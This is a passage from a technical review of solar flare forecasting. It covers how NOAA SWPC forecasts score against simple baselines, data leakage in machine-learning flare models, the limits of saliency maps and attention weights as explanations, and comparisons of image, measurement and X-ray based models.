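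| Forecast | Brier score | Area under ROC curve | TSS, 50% cut-off | HSS, 50% cut-off | TSS, best cut-off | HSS, best cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWPC | 0.11 | 0.87 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| Average of baselines | 0.12 | 0.86 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.43 |
| Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.83 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.54 | 0.39 |
| Climatology | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
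| Naive Bayes | 0.36 | 0.79 | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Persistence | 0.18 | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Camporeale and Berger conclude that SWPC does not outperform the baselines. Persistence and the average of the baselines have a slightly higher TSS at a cut-off of 50 per cent, but SWPC has the best Brier score, the largest area under the curve, and the highest TSS when each forecast uses its best cut-off. SWPC's best TSS falls to 0.54 two days ahead and 0.51 three days ahead, but both are still the highest of any forecast.

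The researchers discount the Brier score because quiet days dominate it. A low score on its own is therefore weak evidence of skill, but all six forecasts covered the same days, so the rarity of flares can't explain why SWPC scored better than the others. A constant forecast of 20.6 per cent would have scored about 0.16, so SWPC's Brier skill score is roughly a third.

It is probably fairer to call SWPC's M-flare forecasts slightly better than the baselines, rather than no better. The result is still uncomfortable, because forecasters who study sunspot reports and use years of experience barely beat an average of simple methods that need only a sunspot number and a list of recent flares.

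For X flares, the choice of cut-off changes the result completely.

| Forecast, one day ahead | Flare days caught, 50% cut-off | Alarms that were false, 50% cut-off | TSS, 50% cut-off | Flare days caught, best cut-off | Alarms that were false, best cut-off | TSS, best cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWPC | 8% | 61% | 0.08 | 93% | 93% | 0.61 |
| Average of baselines | 18% | 81% | 0.16 | 84% | 95% | 0.45 |
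| Naive Bayes | 84% | 95% | 0.40 | 80% | 95% | 0.42 |
| Climatology | 3% | 90% | 0.02 | 38% | 91% | 0.27 |
| Persistence | 21% | 79% | 0.19 | 21% | 79% | 0.19 |

SWPC rarely gives an X flare a chance of 50 per cent or more, so at that cut-off it misses 92 per cent of the days with X flares. At a 5 per cent cut-off it catches nearly all of them, but 13 in every 14 alarms are false. Persistence catches about a fifth of the days with far fewer false alarms, and Camporeale and Berger call it the most balanced method for X flares. Persistence's HSS is 0.19, about twice SWPC's 0.09 at the 5 per cent cut-off. Whether persistence is the better method depends on how much a missed flare and a false alarm would each harm the user.

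### Is the US forecast well calibrated?

Camporeale and Berger find that SWPC's probabilities for M flares are well calibrated across the full range of probabilities one day ahead, but overconfident at longer lead times. When SWPC gave an 80 per cent chance of an M flare three days ahead, one occurred only about 60 per cent of the time. For X flares, the forecasts are overconfident at every lead time, especially when the probability is above 20 per cent, although forecasts that high are too rare to give a smooth curve.

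Elsewhere in the paper, Camporeale and Berger call the X-flare forecasts under-confident because the best cut-off is as low as 5 per cent, and they expect a well-calibrated forecast to have one near 50 per cent. A cut-off of 50 per cent would give the highest accuracy, but a perfectly calibrated forecast has its highest TSS when the cut-off equals the flare rate. X flares occur on 2.6 per cent of days, and 5 per cent is the next value up among the fixed probabilities SWPC uses, such as 1, 2, 5 and 10 per cent. For M flares, the best cut-off is 20 per cent and the flare rate is 20.6 per cent. Good calibration would produce these low cut-offs, so only the reliability diagrams are evidence of poor calibration.

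The NOAA Space Weather Prediction Center's own records also suggest that it was overconfident about X flares. Its *X-class Flare Forecast Verification* contains yearly statistics from 1986 to 2013. In 2001, the average forecast one day ahead was a 10 per cent chance of an X flare, but X flares occurred on only 4.9 per cent of days. In 1999, the figures were 6.5 and 1.1 per cent. In seven of the 12 years with X flares between 1998 and 2013, the forecasts did worse than a constant forecast equal to the average rate of X-flare days that year. This is a demanding comparison, since nobody knows a year's average in advance.

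The NOAA Space Weather Prediction Center (SWPC) had published scores for its own forecasts for decades, so the claim in Camporeale and Berger's abstract that no one had ever comprehensively verified them needs qualification. SWPC's *ROC (Receiver Operating Characteristic) curves* page has yearly results for 1996 to 2016. The 2025 study adds a single test over the whole period and a comparison with several simple methods.

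### After a quiet month and after an X flare

Camporeale and Berger also tested two situations that matter to astronauts. The first, which they call "storm after the calm", is an X flare after more than 30 flare-free days. About 72 per cent of all days in the study followed such a period, so "flare-free" probably means free of X flares, and many of these days may have come soon after M flares.

With a cut-off of 5 per cent, SWPC caught 56 of the 66 days with X flares. It also raised 1,257 false alarms, about 96 per cent of all its alarms. The TSS for these days is 0.67, higher than the 0.61 for all days, even though a larger share of the alarms were false.

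Camporeale and Berger call these results concerning, and for an astronaut outside a spacecraft they are. But much of the false alarm ratio follows from the 5 per cent cut-off, since a forecaster who gives a 5 per cent chance expects no flare 19 times out of 20. X flares occurred on 4.3 per cent of the days with an alarm. With good calibration, the figure would have been at least 5 per cent, so the forecasts were somewhat too high. The 10 missed flares came on days when SWPC had put the chance at 1 or 2 per cent. X flares occurred on fewer than 0.2 per cent of the 5,745 such days, so these probabilities were not too low, but SWPC's forecasters could not tell the 10 days with missed flares from the rest.

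The second test covered the three days after each X flare, when mission planners want to know whether it is safe to go outside. SWPC correctly forecast 150 of the 151 days with another X flare but correctly identified only 38 of the 614 quiet days, which gives a TSS of about 0.06. Again, the low score is partly due to the 5 per cent cut-off. X flares occurred on about 20 per cent of these days, so even a well-calibrated forecast would seldom drop below 5 per cent. A cut-off nearer 20 per cent would have been a fairer test of whether the forecasts help to show when the danger has passed.

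### The case for the forecasters

*Space Weather* published the verification in October 2025 after peer review, and SWPC's forecasters do not appear to have published a reply. The best evidence in their favour is an older study by Crown, which compared their regional forecasts with the look-up table alone, using more than 31,000 daily records of active regions from 1996 to 2008. For X flares, the forecasters had an HSS of 0.455, compared with 0.151 for the table. They predicted 49 per cent of the cases with X flares, against 25 per cent for the table.

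Human judgement therefore improved on the table's forecasts. But forecasters take a region's recent flares into account, so part of the gain may come from persistence, which Crown did not test separately. Experience made little difference. Forecasters with up to three years in the job had a Brier score of 0.047, compared with 0.044 for those with more than ten years.

*A Comparison of Flare Forecasting Methods. III. Systematic Behaviors* (Leka, Park and colleagues, 2019) found that forecasts seemed to improve when they included recent flares or involved a human forecaster. The comparison covered only a few methods and two fairly quiet years.

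Camporeale and Berger recommend that SWPC keep its forecasters and give them simple baselines, such as persistence, and proven machine-learning models as additional guidance. They also recommend that SWPC publish verification results regularly, and that developers run the same tests before claiming that a new model is an advance. Berger has since begun checking other SWPC products, and Jordan and Berger (2026) compare the center's forecasts of geomagnetic activity and solar radio emission with similarly simple baselines.

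## Whether models learn warning signs or memorise regions

An active region stays in view for up to two weeks, and its images barely change from hour to hour. If researchers split their images at random into training and test sets, nearly every test image will closely resemble one in the training set. A network can then score well by recognising a region it has already seen and repeating the answer it learned. This is a form of data leakage, in which information from the test set reaches a model during training and inflates its score.

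i4Ds, the group behind the SDOBenchmark images that Alatoom and Nikolaou used, compares the problem to training a network to recognise cats on ten million photographs from one neighbourhood. The collection is huge, but if it shows the same 100 cats over and over, the network will learn the features of those 100 and may fail on any other cat.

A simple rule shows how much leakage can inflate a score. Suppose a region is visible for 13 days, with one image an hour, and produces a single M flare halfway through. The right answer to "will it flare within 24 hours?" is yes for 24 of the 312 images and no for the other 288. The rule copies the answer for the image from an hour earlier, so it is wrong only twice, when the answer changes to yes and when it changes back. Its TSS is 23/24 − 1/288, or about 0.95, although it contains no knowledge of the Sun. A forecaster could not use it, because the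 answer for an hour ago depends on whether the region flares in the next 23 hours.

### Splitting by sample, by region and by date

Researchers divide their data in three main ways, and a high score means something different in each case.

| Division | What a high score shows | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| By sample, at random | The model fits regions it has already seen | The training set contains near-copies of the test samples |
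| By active region | The model works on new regions from the same years | Regions on the disk together may affect each other, and the test covers no new period |
| By date | The model works in a different period | The test period may have few strong flares, and some regions may straddle the boundary |

A random split leaks information between the training and test sets even if there are few images of each region. If 80 per cent of the samples go into training and a test sample has four others from the same region, the chance that at least one of the four is in the training set is 99.8 per cent (1 − 0.2⁴). Many datasets also contain overlapping samples. *Predicting Solar Flares Using CNN and LSTM on Two Solar Cycles* (Sun, Bobra and colleagues, 2022) cuts each region's history into 24-hour stretches that start 96 minutes apart, so neighbouring samples share 93 per cent of their data. It keeps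 all the samples from a region on the same side of the split.

Random splits were once common. *Identifying Solar Flare Precursors Using Time Series of SDO/HMI Images* (2019) split flares randomly by default and repeated the split 20 times, although it also tried splits by year and by region. Repeating a random split shows how much the score varies, but every repeat has the same leak between training and test data. *How to Train Your Flare Prediction Model* (2021) points out that random sampling also hides overfitting. Researchers normally detect overfitting when a model does much worse on data held back from training, but near-copies of the training data in the held-back set make that gap disappear.

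Splitting by region removes the near-copies, but data on the two sides of the split can still be related. Sun and colleagues note that two regions on the disk at the same time are not fully independent, because of sympathetic flares. The software that cuts regions out of SDO's magnetic maps also sometimes puts several of NOAA's numbered regions in one patch, or divides one numbered region between patches, so a split by patch could leave parts of the same numbered region on both sides. *Predicting solar flares with machine learning* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) found such mismatches in 20 per cent of patches.

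*Incorporating Polar Field Data for Improved Solar Flare Prediction* (2022) compares all three kinds of split and describes a split by month as the closest to real forecasting. But a region that is visible for 13 days has a more than 40 per cent chance of being in view when the month changes, so it can appear in both the training and test data. Bauer and colleagues dealt with this in ARENA, their full-disk model, by removing December and March from the training data when they held back January and February to check the model.

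Splits by date have a different weakness. Flares follow the 11-year solar cycle, so a test year may contain no major flares. *The Deep Learning-Based Dual-Branch Multimodal Fusion Model for Solar Flare Prediction* (2026) gives this as a reason to split by region instead.

Pretraining can also cause leakage. Surya, a large model that Bauer and colleagues used for comparison, first learned to predict the next image of the Sun from years of SDO data. Flares are visible in those images, so testing its flare forecasts on the same years would not be fair. Bauer and colleagues therefore tested Surya only on 2020 to 2024, which its developers had left out of pretraining.

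SDOBenchmark puts different regions in its training and test sets, which rules out the simplest kind of memorising, where a model recognises a region it saw in training. This applies to Alatoom and Nikolaou's model if they kept that split, but the press report does not describe how they divided the data.

### The same network on familiar and new regions

In *Explainable AI for Solar Flare Prediction*, Zheng, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested one convolutional network on both kinds of region. They used 2,699 patches of the Sun from May 2010 to September 2022. The network received four maps of a region's magnetic field and predicted whether the region would produce a flare of class C or above within 24 hours.

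The researchers first held out all samples from some regions, then split the remaining samples at random. This gave two test sets of about 3,090 samples each, one from new regions and one from regions that also appeared in training. The false alarm rates below are calculated from the researchers' other figures.

| Test set | Flares caught | Quiet cases flagged | TSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regions also in training | 90.7% | 14.5% | 0.762 |
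| New regions | 87.3% | 13.9% | 0.734 |

The network did slightly better on regions from its training data, but most of its skill carried over to new ones. If it had only memorised the training regions, it would have scored close to 0 on the new ones.

The advantage on familiar regions came entirely from catching more flares, since the false alarm rate was no lower. This could be because Zheng and colleagues kept every sample that preceded a flare but only one quiet sample per region per day, so the training set contained many more near-copies of flare samples than of quiet ones.

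The gap of 0.028 could also be due to chance. If all the samples were independent, the difference between two such scores would have a standard error of about 0.017. Samples from the same region are not independent, so the real uncertainty is larger. Zheng and colleagues conclude that shared regions may inflate scores somewhat, and leave a systematic study to others.

Zheng and colleagues' result doesn't show that leakage is harmless in general. A larger network, or one trained on every available image, could memorise more. They also chose their final network using a validation set in which more than half the samples came from familiar regions, which could favour versions that memorise.

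### One solar cycle is a narrow test

New regions from the same years still come from a Sun at a similar stage of its cycle. SDOBenchmark covers 2012 to 2017, and the counts by Wang and colleagues show that the Sun changed considerably even in that time.

| Year | Active regions | M flares | X flares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 168 | 124 | 7 |
| 2013 | 183 | 97 | 12 |
| 2014 | 194 | 194 | 16 |
| 2015 | 143 | 128 | 2 |
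| 2016 | 109 | 15 | 0 |
| 2017 | 52 | 37 | 4 |

These years include the peak of Solar Cycle 24 and most of its decline, but not the minimum of 2018 to 2020 or any of Cycle 25, which became very active from 2023. Sun and colleagues describe Cycle 24 as the weakest in a century, so a model trained on it had few examples of the most violent regions.

Wang and colleagues tested whether the choice of years matters. They trained a network on four of the years from 2011 to 2015, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this for each year. The scores differed considerably, and the network raised the fewest false alarms in 2015. Two simple linear models did the same, which suggests that the 2015 regions had different magnetic properties on average.

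They then trained and tested separately on data from 2011 to 2014 and from 2015 to 2018, with the same ratio of flaring to quiet samples in both periods. For flares of class C and above, the scores were clearly better in the later period, again mainly because of fewer false alarms. For class M and above, the difference was much less clear. Large and small flares occurred in similar proportions in the two periods, so the mix of flare sizes could not explain the result.

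Solar activity may affect false alarms more generally. In *Investigating Performance Trends of Simulated Real-time Solar Flare Predictions*, Goodwin, Sadykov and Martens (2024) ran several types of model as if they were in daily use. The share of quiet cases that triggered an alarm tended to rise with the Sun's background X-ray brightness.

ARENA's results fit this pattern. Bauer and colleagues trained it on data from 2010 to 2016 and tested it on later years. The figures below are medians across five versions of the model.

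| Test period | Flare cases caught | Quiet cases flagged | Alarms that were right | TSS | Heidke skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 82% | 12% | 28% | 0.69 | 0.36 |
| 2017–2024 | 94% | 33% | 47% | 0.61 | 0.45 |

Over the longer period, ARENA caught more of the flares but flagged nearly three times as large a share of the quiet cases. That share averages in the quiet years around solar minimum, so the false alarm rate in the busy years was probably above 33 per cent. Strong flares were much more common in the later years, so a larger share of the alarms were right and the Heidke score was higher. The model looks worse by TSS but better by the Heidke score.

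*JW-Flare* (2025) reports a clearer decline for a forecasting model based on a large language model that can process images. The developers trained the model on data from 2010 to 2018. On SDO data from January to June 2024, it predicted 71 per cent of flares and had a TSS of 0.64, significantly below its score on the original test set. The developers attribute the decline to the gap in time and the different level of solar activity.

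Researchers can reduce the mismatch by choosing training data to suit the current phase of the solar cycle. *Operational solar flare forecasting via video-based deep learning* divides the cycle into rising, maximum and declining phases. It identifies the current phase, calculates how common each type of sample was in that phase of the previous cycle, and builds a training set with the same proportions. This assumes that successive cycles are alike, but Cycle 24 was much weaker than Cycle 23.

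Training on more than one cycle also seems to help. Sun and colleagues combined SDO's magnetic maps with coarser ones from an older satellite that covered Cycle 23, and one of their two networks had a significantly higher TSS when trained on both cycles. But there is little more data to add. The flare record that Kadakol and colleagues use for training runs from 1995 to 2020 and contains only two complete cycles.

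### How JW-FD_V2 splits its regions

*JW-FD_V2* (Shao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a much larger dataset with a stricter protocol. The dataset contains about two million magnetic images of 3,083 active regions from 2011 to 2025. Of these regions, 2,469 are for training, 307 for validation (choosing settings such as the alarm cut-off) and 307 for the final test. All images of a given region are in the same set.

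A purely random draw could easily leave the test set with almost no X-class regions. To prevent this, the researchers sorted the regions into six groups according to their strongest flares, from several X flares down to none. If a group was large enough, they also divided it by the number of images per region. They then shuffled the regions in each group and split them 8:1:1.

They rejected the result unless it passed several checks:

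- The validation and test sets each had to contain at least five regions with an X flare and five whose strongest flare was between M5 and X1.
- For each of four flare thresholds, neither set could have more than twice as many flare images as the other.
- The average magnetic flux, and the average length of the boundary between magnetic polarities, had to differ by less than 0.3 standard deviations between the two sets.

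A computer tried shuffles in a fixed order, and 3,908 failed the checks before one passed. The checks use only the regions and their flares, not any model's score, so the search does not favour any forecasting method. But it makes the test set resemble the validation set more closely than next year's solar data would.

The two million images average about 650 per region, and Shao and colleagues warn against treating them as independent. For example, the test set's 850 images from the 24 hours before an X-class flare come from only six regions. Swin-B, an image transformer, correctly flagged all 850, but a model with a 61 per cent chance of catching each region would catch all six about 5 per cent of the time. About 98 per cent of Swin-B's X-flare alarms were false.

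There are so few X-class regions that a single wrong label also matters. The researchers checked ultraviolet images and reassigned two X flares, one from 2012 and one from 2024, each to a neighbouring region.

The training and test regions both come from the full 15-year period. Shao and colleagues therefore say their split measures how well a model forecasts flares in new regions under similar solar conditions, not whether it would work in another solar cycle. The images are dated, so other researchers can build a test on later years.

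### What heat maps reveal

Another way to find out what a network has learned is to ask which parts of an image affect its answer. Zheng and colleagues used Grad-CAM, a method that produces a heat map. It takes the feature maps A₁, A₂ and so on from the network's last convolutional layer, each of which shows where the network detected one pattern. It then calculates how strongly the flare score would respond to a small change in each map, and uses the average response αₖ as a weight:

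heat map = Σₖ αₖAₖ

Bright areas raise the model's flare score, and negative areas lower it. The researchers kept both and outlined the areas with the strongest effect in either direction.

To check whether these areas are physically meaningful, they calculated 16 standard magnetic measurements, such as total flux and electric current, inside them and inside two outlines based on physics: the whole active region, and a narrow strip along the boundary between opposite polarities. They trained three simpler models on each set of measurements. The results below are for samples that had all three outlines.

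| Simple model | TSS, heat-map areas | TSS, whole region | TSS, polarity boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Random forest | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| Support vector machine | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.36 |

The heat-map areas were about as informative as the whole region and more informative than the boundary strip. So the network responds to places that matter for flares, but the test doesn't show that it found anything the standard outline misses. Randomly placed areas of the same size within the region would have been a useful control. Half the test samples came from regions that were also in the training set, which could have raised all the scores.

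A second measurement describes how mixed the magnetic field is. If Nₚ and Nₙ are the numbers of pixels with a positive or negative field stronger than 150 gauss, the polarity imbalance index is

PII = |Nₚ − Nₙ| / (Nₚ + Nₙ)

The index is 0 for an even mixture of magnetic polarities and 1 for a single polarity. In regions that went on to flare, the areas that raised the flare score had a typical index of about 0.33, which means twice as many pixels of one polarity as of the other. The areas that lowered the score mostly had an index near 1. In quiet regions, one polarity tended to dominate in both kinds of area.

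This agrees with the long-standing view that magnetically complex regions flare more. It is weaker evidence against memorising, because a network that recognised individual regions would probably also rely on the strong, tangled fields that distinguish them. The score of 0.734 on new regions is better evidence on that question.

Heat maps may be more useful for finding mistakes. Sun and colleagues used a related method, Integrated Gradients, which assigns every pixel a share of the prediction. It traced some flare predictions to new magnetic field rising through the surface, a plausible warning sign. But it also showed that a measurement error pushed their network towards predicting a flare. The magnetograms show only the field along the line of sight, so a slanted field near the Sun's edge can appear to have the wrong polarity. This creates a false boundary between opposite polarities, of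 the kind associated with flares.

Some saliency methods produce convincing maps that have little to do with the network, and nobody has a correct map to check them against. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random ones and, in another test, trained networks on scrambled labels. A map that reflects what the network learned should change in both cases. Grad-CAM passed these tests and Guided Backpropagation failed. However, *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the task, and Guided Backpropagation passed a modified version of the tests.

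Passing also shows only that a map depends on what the network learned. *Automated Solar Radio Burst Detection Using Deep Learning on Augmented e-Callisto Data* (2026) uses similar maps to check a detector of solar radio bursts, and warns that the maps alone do not establish what caused a prediction. The maps did help the detector's developers find recordings labelled "no burst" that appeared to contain one.

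### Does attention find the region that flared?

ARENA's attention weights rank the active regions on the Sun's disk, so it needs no separate heat map. When Bauer and colleagues checked the ranking against a catalogue of flare sources, the top-ranked region matched the catalogued source 87.1 per cent of the time.

The cases in this test were easier than average. The catalogue identifies the source of only about 65 per cent of strong flares, so the researchers had to leave out the rest. This removed about 70 per cent of the flare cases that ARENA had missed in 2017, but only about 20 per cent of those it had caught. The researchers suggest that some of the excluded flares may have started outside any active region, where ARENA could not have found them.

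The Sun also had few regions in 2017, so a guess at a flare's source would have been right fairly often. Picking the largest region, or the one that had flared most recently, could do well without a neural network, but Bauer and colleagues don't report how often either was the source.

The attention weights are supposed to show which region determined the forecast, while the catalogue records which region flared. Even if the most heavily weighted region were always the one that flared, the model could still base its forecasts partly on other regions.

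### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers who study language models have argued about whether attention weights explain predictions since Jain and Wallace (2019) tested text classifiers in *Attention is not Explanation*. Jain and Wallace reasoned that if the weights explain a prediction, removing the words with the largest weights should change it most. For film reviews, the correlation between ranking words by weight and ranking them by the effect of removing them was only about 0.3, where 1 is perfect agreement.

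The researchers also searched for different attention weights that would leave the prediction unchanged. In one negative review, the network's attention fell mainly on the word "waste". When they moved the attention to other words, including "was", the network still gave the review a 1 per cent chance of being positive.

For example, suppose two patches of the Sun both have a value of 0.8 for some feature. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give an average of 0.8, and so do weights of 0.1 and 0.9, but a forecaster would credit a different patch depending on which pair of weights they saw.

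Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, changed the attention weights in trained text classifiers and concluded, more mildly, that attention gives a noisy indication of which inputs matter but is "by no means a fail-safe indicator".

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the weak correlations but object to the search for alternative weights. A network calculates its attention weights with parts trained together with the rest of the model, so changing the weights by hand, one review at a time, doesn't show that any trained network would produce the alternatives. They also argue that a prediction can have more than one valid explanation, and that attention may provide one of them.

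"Attention is not not Explanation" tested whether attention weights can explain a model's predictions. One test gave every word the same weight. On a task of sorting news articles, this lowered the F1 score only from 0.964 to 0.960, so attention could not have explained much there. Another test transferred the trained weights to a simpler network that processed each word separately. On hospital notes about diabetes, this network scored 0.40 with equal weights, 0.70 when it learned its own weights and 0.75 with the transferred ones. It scored only 0.50 with alternative weights, taken from a network trained to produce weights unlike the originals. The original weights therefore contained information about which words mattered. On notes about anaemia, though, the alternative weights worked just as well as the originals.

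This dispute applies only partly to solar models. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) points out that the dispute was mostly about text classifiers with a single attention layer, whereas a transformer has many. After several layers, each patch of an image contains information from all the others, so a large weight on one patch doesn't necessarily mean that that part of the Sun mattered. This is another reason not to rank wavelengths by the channel weights in Alatoom and Nikolaou's model.

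ARENA is closer to the kind of network in which attention best reflects importance. Jain and Wallace also tested networks that process each word separately and then take a weighted average, as ARENA does with regions. In these networks, the correlation between attention and another measure of importance rose from 0.37 to about 0.65 for film reviews.

Medical research gives less reason to trust attention weights. ARENA's type of attention comes from methods for finding diseased tissue among many patches of a scan. *CAR-MIL* (2026) found that removing the patches with the largest weights did not steadily lower such a model's confidence, although it should have if the model based its prediction on those patches. *Probabilistic smooth attention for deep multiple instance learning in medical imaging* (2025) found that two related methods gave high attention to healthy patches.

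### A dangerous region or an imminent flare

The most direct test of ARENA's attention would be to delete the region with the largest weight and see whether the forecast changes. Something similar happened naturally in July 2017. One region received most of the attention for days and produced two strong flares, and the forecast probability stayed high. The probability dropped when the region disappeared from the data on 18 July. This suggests that the region was driving the forecast, though it is only one case.

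The same episode also shows that ARENA had not learned to detect when a flare was near. Its flare probability was high before the 24-hour window of the first flare opened and stayed high after the flares were over, which produced a run of false alarms on either side. Many of its other false alarms in 2017 were also close in time to correct alarms. Bauer and colleagues conclude that the model seems to learn a region's general tendency to flare, which is more useful than memorising regions because it works on new ones.

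The usual scores hardly distinguish a model that has learned warning signs from one that has memorised regions. Suppose a test covers 100 new regions for ten days each. Ten of the regions are dangerous and have a strong flare within 24 hours on half of their days, while the other 90 never flare. A model that always predicts a flare for the ten dangerous regions and never for the rest catches all 50 flare cases and wrongly flags 50 of the 950 cases without a flare. Its TSS is 0.95, although its forecast for each region never changes.

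To find out whether a model detects approaching flares, researchers would have to compare its forecasts for the same region on days before a flare and on quieter days. SDOBenchmark has only a few samples of each region, so it allows few such comparisons.

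## Whether transformers and images forecast better than simpler methods

Alatoom and Nikolaou's design depends on three claims: that images hold more useful information than a short list of magnetic measurements, that ultraviolet images add something to magnetograms, and that a transformer makes better use of the data than an older kind of network. A good score for the whole model would not show which of these is true. Researchers would have to change one part of a model at a time and test both versions on the same samples, which they seldom do.

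### Three earlier models

Many researchers still compare their models with one that Monica Bobra and Sébastien Couvidat published in 2015. It described each active region with up to 25 numbers calculated from SDO's magnetic maps, such as the total vertical electric current, and used no images. A support vector machine, a method that finds the widest gap between two groups of points, then separated flaring regions from quiet ones. Cao and Zhao (2026), in *Solar Flare Prediction Using a Hybrid Convolutional Neural Network and Transformer Model*, quote a recall of 0.805 from that work, averaged over flaring and quiet cases. This corresponds to a true skill statistic (TSS) of 2 × 0.805 − 1 = 0.61, though a different cut-off would give a different value.

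The Flare Transformer, which Kanta Kaneda and colleagues introduced in 2022, added images as input. One part processes magnetograms, another processes measurements of sunspots, and attention relates the two over time. Its TSS for flares of class M and above was 0.530 in tests on data from 2014 to 2017, according to *Deep Space Weather Model*.

SolarFlareNet, by Yasser Abduallah and colleagues (2023), uses nine magnetic measurements, taken every 12 minutes over 108 minutes, instead of images. It passes them through convolutional layers, a recurrent network (which processes a sequence step by step and retains information from earlier steps) and transformer layers. *Solar flare forecasting with foundational transformer models* gives SolarFlareNet's TSS as 0.84 for M flares and above within 24 hours. SolarFlareNet's forecast window starts at the beginning of the input instead of the end, but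 about 22 of the 24 hours remain after the last reading, so the early start probably explains little of the high score.

### Images against magnetic measurements

The most direct test of images comes from the Flare Transformer, whose skill seems to have come mostly from hand-made sunspot measurements. Without them, its TSS fell from 0.530 to 0.198 and its Brier skill score from 0.082 to −1.770. The image-only TSS varied widely between test periods (standard deviation 0.371), and a network designed for images alone might have done better.

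Measurements have two advantages over images. A formula can calculate magnetic shear directly, whereas a network given images would have to learn it from a few thousand examples. Many measurements also come from maps of the magnetic field's full direction, which ordinary magnetograms don't show. Comparisons between images and measurements therefore often use different underlying data for each.

*EVEREST* (Žilinskas, Shorten and Mareček, 2026) presents a transformer that has the highest scores among recent models and uses no images. The model is small, with about 810,000 parameters, and uses the same nine measurements as SolarFlareNet. It weighs the time steps with a single attention operation and turns the weighted average into a probability. Its TSS for the next 24 hours is 0.973 for flares of class C and above and 0.907 for M5 and above, tested on regions that were not in the training set.

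A TSS of 0.973 requires a model to predict at least 97.3 per cent of the flares and to raise false alarms in at most 2.7 per cent of the quiet cases. That would be very surprising for an event whose trigger is so hard to see. The M5 score also rises as the forecast window lengthens, from 0.907 at 24 hours to 0.936 at 48 and 0.966 at 72. If the model mainly recognises regions that are prone to flare, a longer window would help it, because those regions have more time to flare.

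Another reason for doubt is that, in one of the EVEREST team's own checks, removing an extra output used during training lowered the 72-hour score for M5 flares by 0.650. This output learns from the same yes-or-no labels as the main one and adds no new data, so removing it should not have such a large effect. The training may be unstable, or the test data may include very few M5 flares. Žilinskas and colleagues name the lack of images as a limitation but have not shown that adding images would improve the forecasts.

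*The Deep Learning-Based Dual-Branch Multimodal Fusion Model for Solar Flare Prediction* describes a model that combines both kinds of input, taking magnetograms and ten magnetic measurements. Convolutional layers cut each magnetogram into patches of two sizes, and attention adds information from the measurements to the patches. The researchers used 134,250 samples from May 2010 to May 2023 and split them by region. For flares of class C and above within 24 hours, the TSS was only 0.42 with the natural mix of flaring and quiet cases.

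A model using both images and measurements scored less than half as high as EVEREST, which used measurements alone, for the same flare threshold and forecast window. Adding images can't plausibly lower the score that much, so most of the gap probably comes from how the two teams selected and labelled their samples.

The dual-branch model's abstract gives a TSS of 0.661 instead, apparently from a second dataset in which the researchers had balanced the two classes. Randomly balancing the test set should not change the TSS much. Training on balanced data could have improved the model, and running the retrained version on the original, unbalanced test set would show whether it did.

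The TSS of 0.780 for X flares, also highlighted in the abstract, comes from a task with no quiet samples, where the model only has to decide whether a flare will be C, M or X. The researchers had 527 images that preceded an X flare, but their five test sets contain 5,819 in total. Each image therefore appears about 11 times on average, as rotated or mirrored copies, so the score rests on much less independent evidence than the sample count suggests.

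The strongest evidence for images comes from *Deep Space Weather Model*, whose model, Deep SWM, uses only images and has a TSS of 0.543. The Flare Transformer scored about the same using both images and measurements, though the test years differed. Images can evidently supply much of the information that the measurements do, but none of these tests shows that they supply more.

### X-ray readings and no images

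In 2025, *Solar flare forecasting with foundational transformer models* compared three transformers that other groups had already trained on large collections of everyday data. The image model was trained on about 10 billion pictures, the video model on about 300,000 clips, and the time-series model on records such as energy use, transport and sales. The researchers adapted each one to forecast flares of class M and above within 24 hours.

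The image model received a single magnetogram of an active region and had a TSS of 0.646. The video model received 16 magnetograms and had a TSS of 0.604. The time-series model received no images, only a day of GOES X-ray readings, one per minute, and a record of which minutes fell within a flare. It had a TSS of 0.736.

The time-series model forecasts whether a flare will occur anywhere on the Sun, while the others forecast for one region, so the comparison may not show that an X-ray record is more useful than images of the magnetic field. The X-ray record also includes recent flares, so some of the model's skill presumably comes from predicting that recent activity will continue.

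X-ray data may also have leaked between the training and test sets. The dataset contains 20,755 non-overlapping 24-hour pieces of the record since 1995, but that period has only about 11,000 days. Many days must appear more than once, presumably because two GOES satellites were recording at the same time. If copies of the same day are in both sets, the score is too high.

The gap is even wider on the Heidke skill score, where the X-ray model scored 0.691 and the image model 0.261. Much of this difference arises because flares followed 16.8 per cent of the X-ray test samples but only 3.5 per cent of the images. If flares were as common in the image test as in the X-ray test, the image model would score about 0.57 with the same hit rate and false alarm rate, which is still below the X-ray model but much closer.

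Even with these doubts, the result sets a useful standard. X-ray readings are easy to obtain, arrive within minutes and need no image processing, so a full-disk image model that can't beat forecasts based on them for the same days has not yet justified the extra processing it requires.

### Whether ultraviolet channels help

A clean test of the ultraviolet channels would be to train the same network twice, once on magnetograms alone and once with ultraviolet images added, and compare the results on the same samples. Most of the published evidence comes from slightly different tests.

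*Solar flare forecasting with foundational transformer models* reviews several of these studies. Francisco and colleagues (2025) trained a convolutional network on full-disk images and found that ultraviolet images gave slightly better forecasts than magnetograms, with a TSS of 0.61. This comparison does not show how well the two kinds of image work together. The same group's earlier model, VideoLENS (2024), did about 5 per cent better with three ultraviolet channels than with one. That result shows that ultraviolet channels can complement each other, but not that they improve forecasts when added to a magnetogram.

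In the 2023 study by Sun and colleagues, by contrast, the 94 Å channel did better alone. But that study's score of 0.92 is so far above the two later models' scores of 0.61 and 0.65 that differences in the samples probably matter more than the wavelengths.

Deep SWM and Surya, two of the largest recent projects, both use ultraviolet and magnetic images, with ten channels in Deep SWM and 13 in Surya. Their developers tested the effect of removing or replacing parts of the network but did not test removing channels, so the models' scores are weak evidence of how much the ultraviolet images help.

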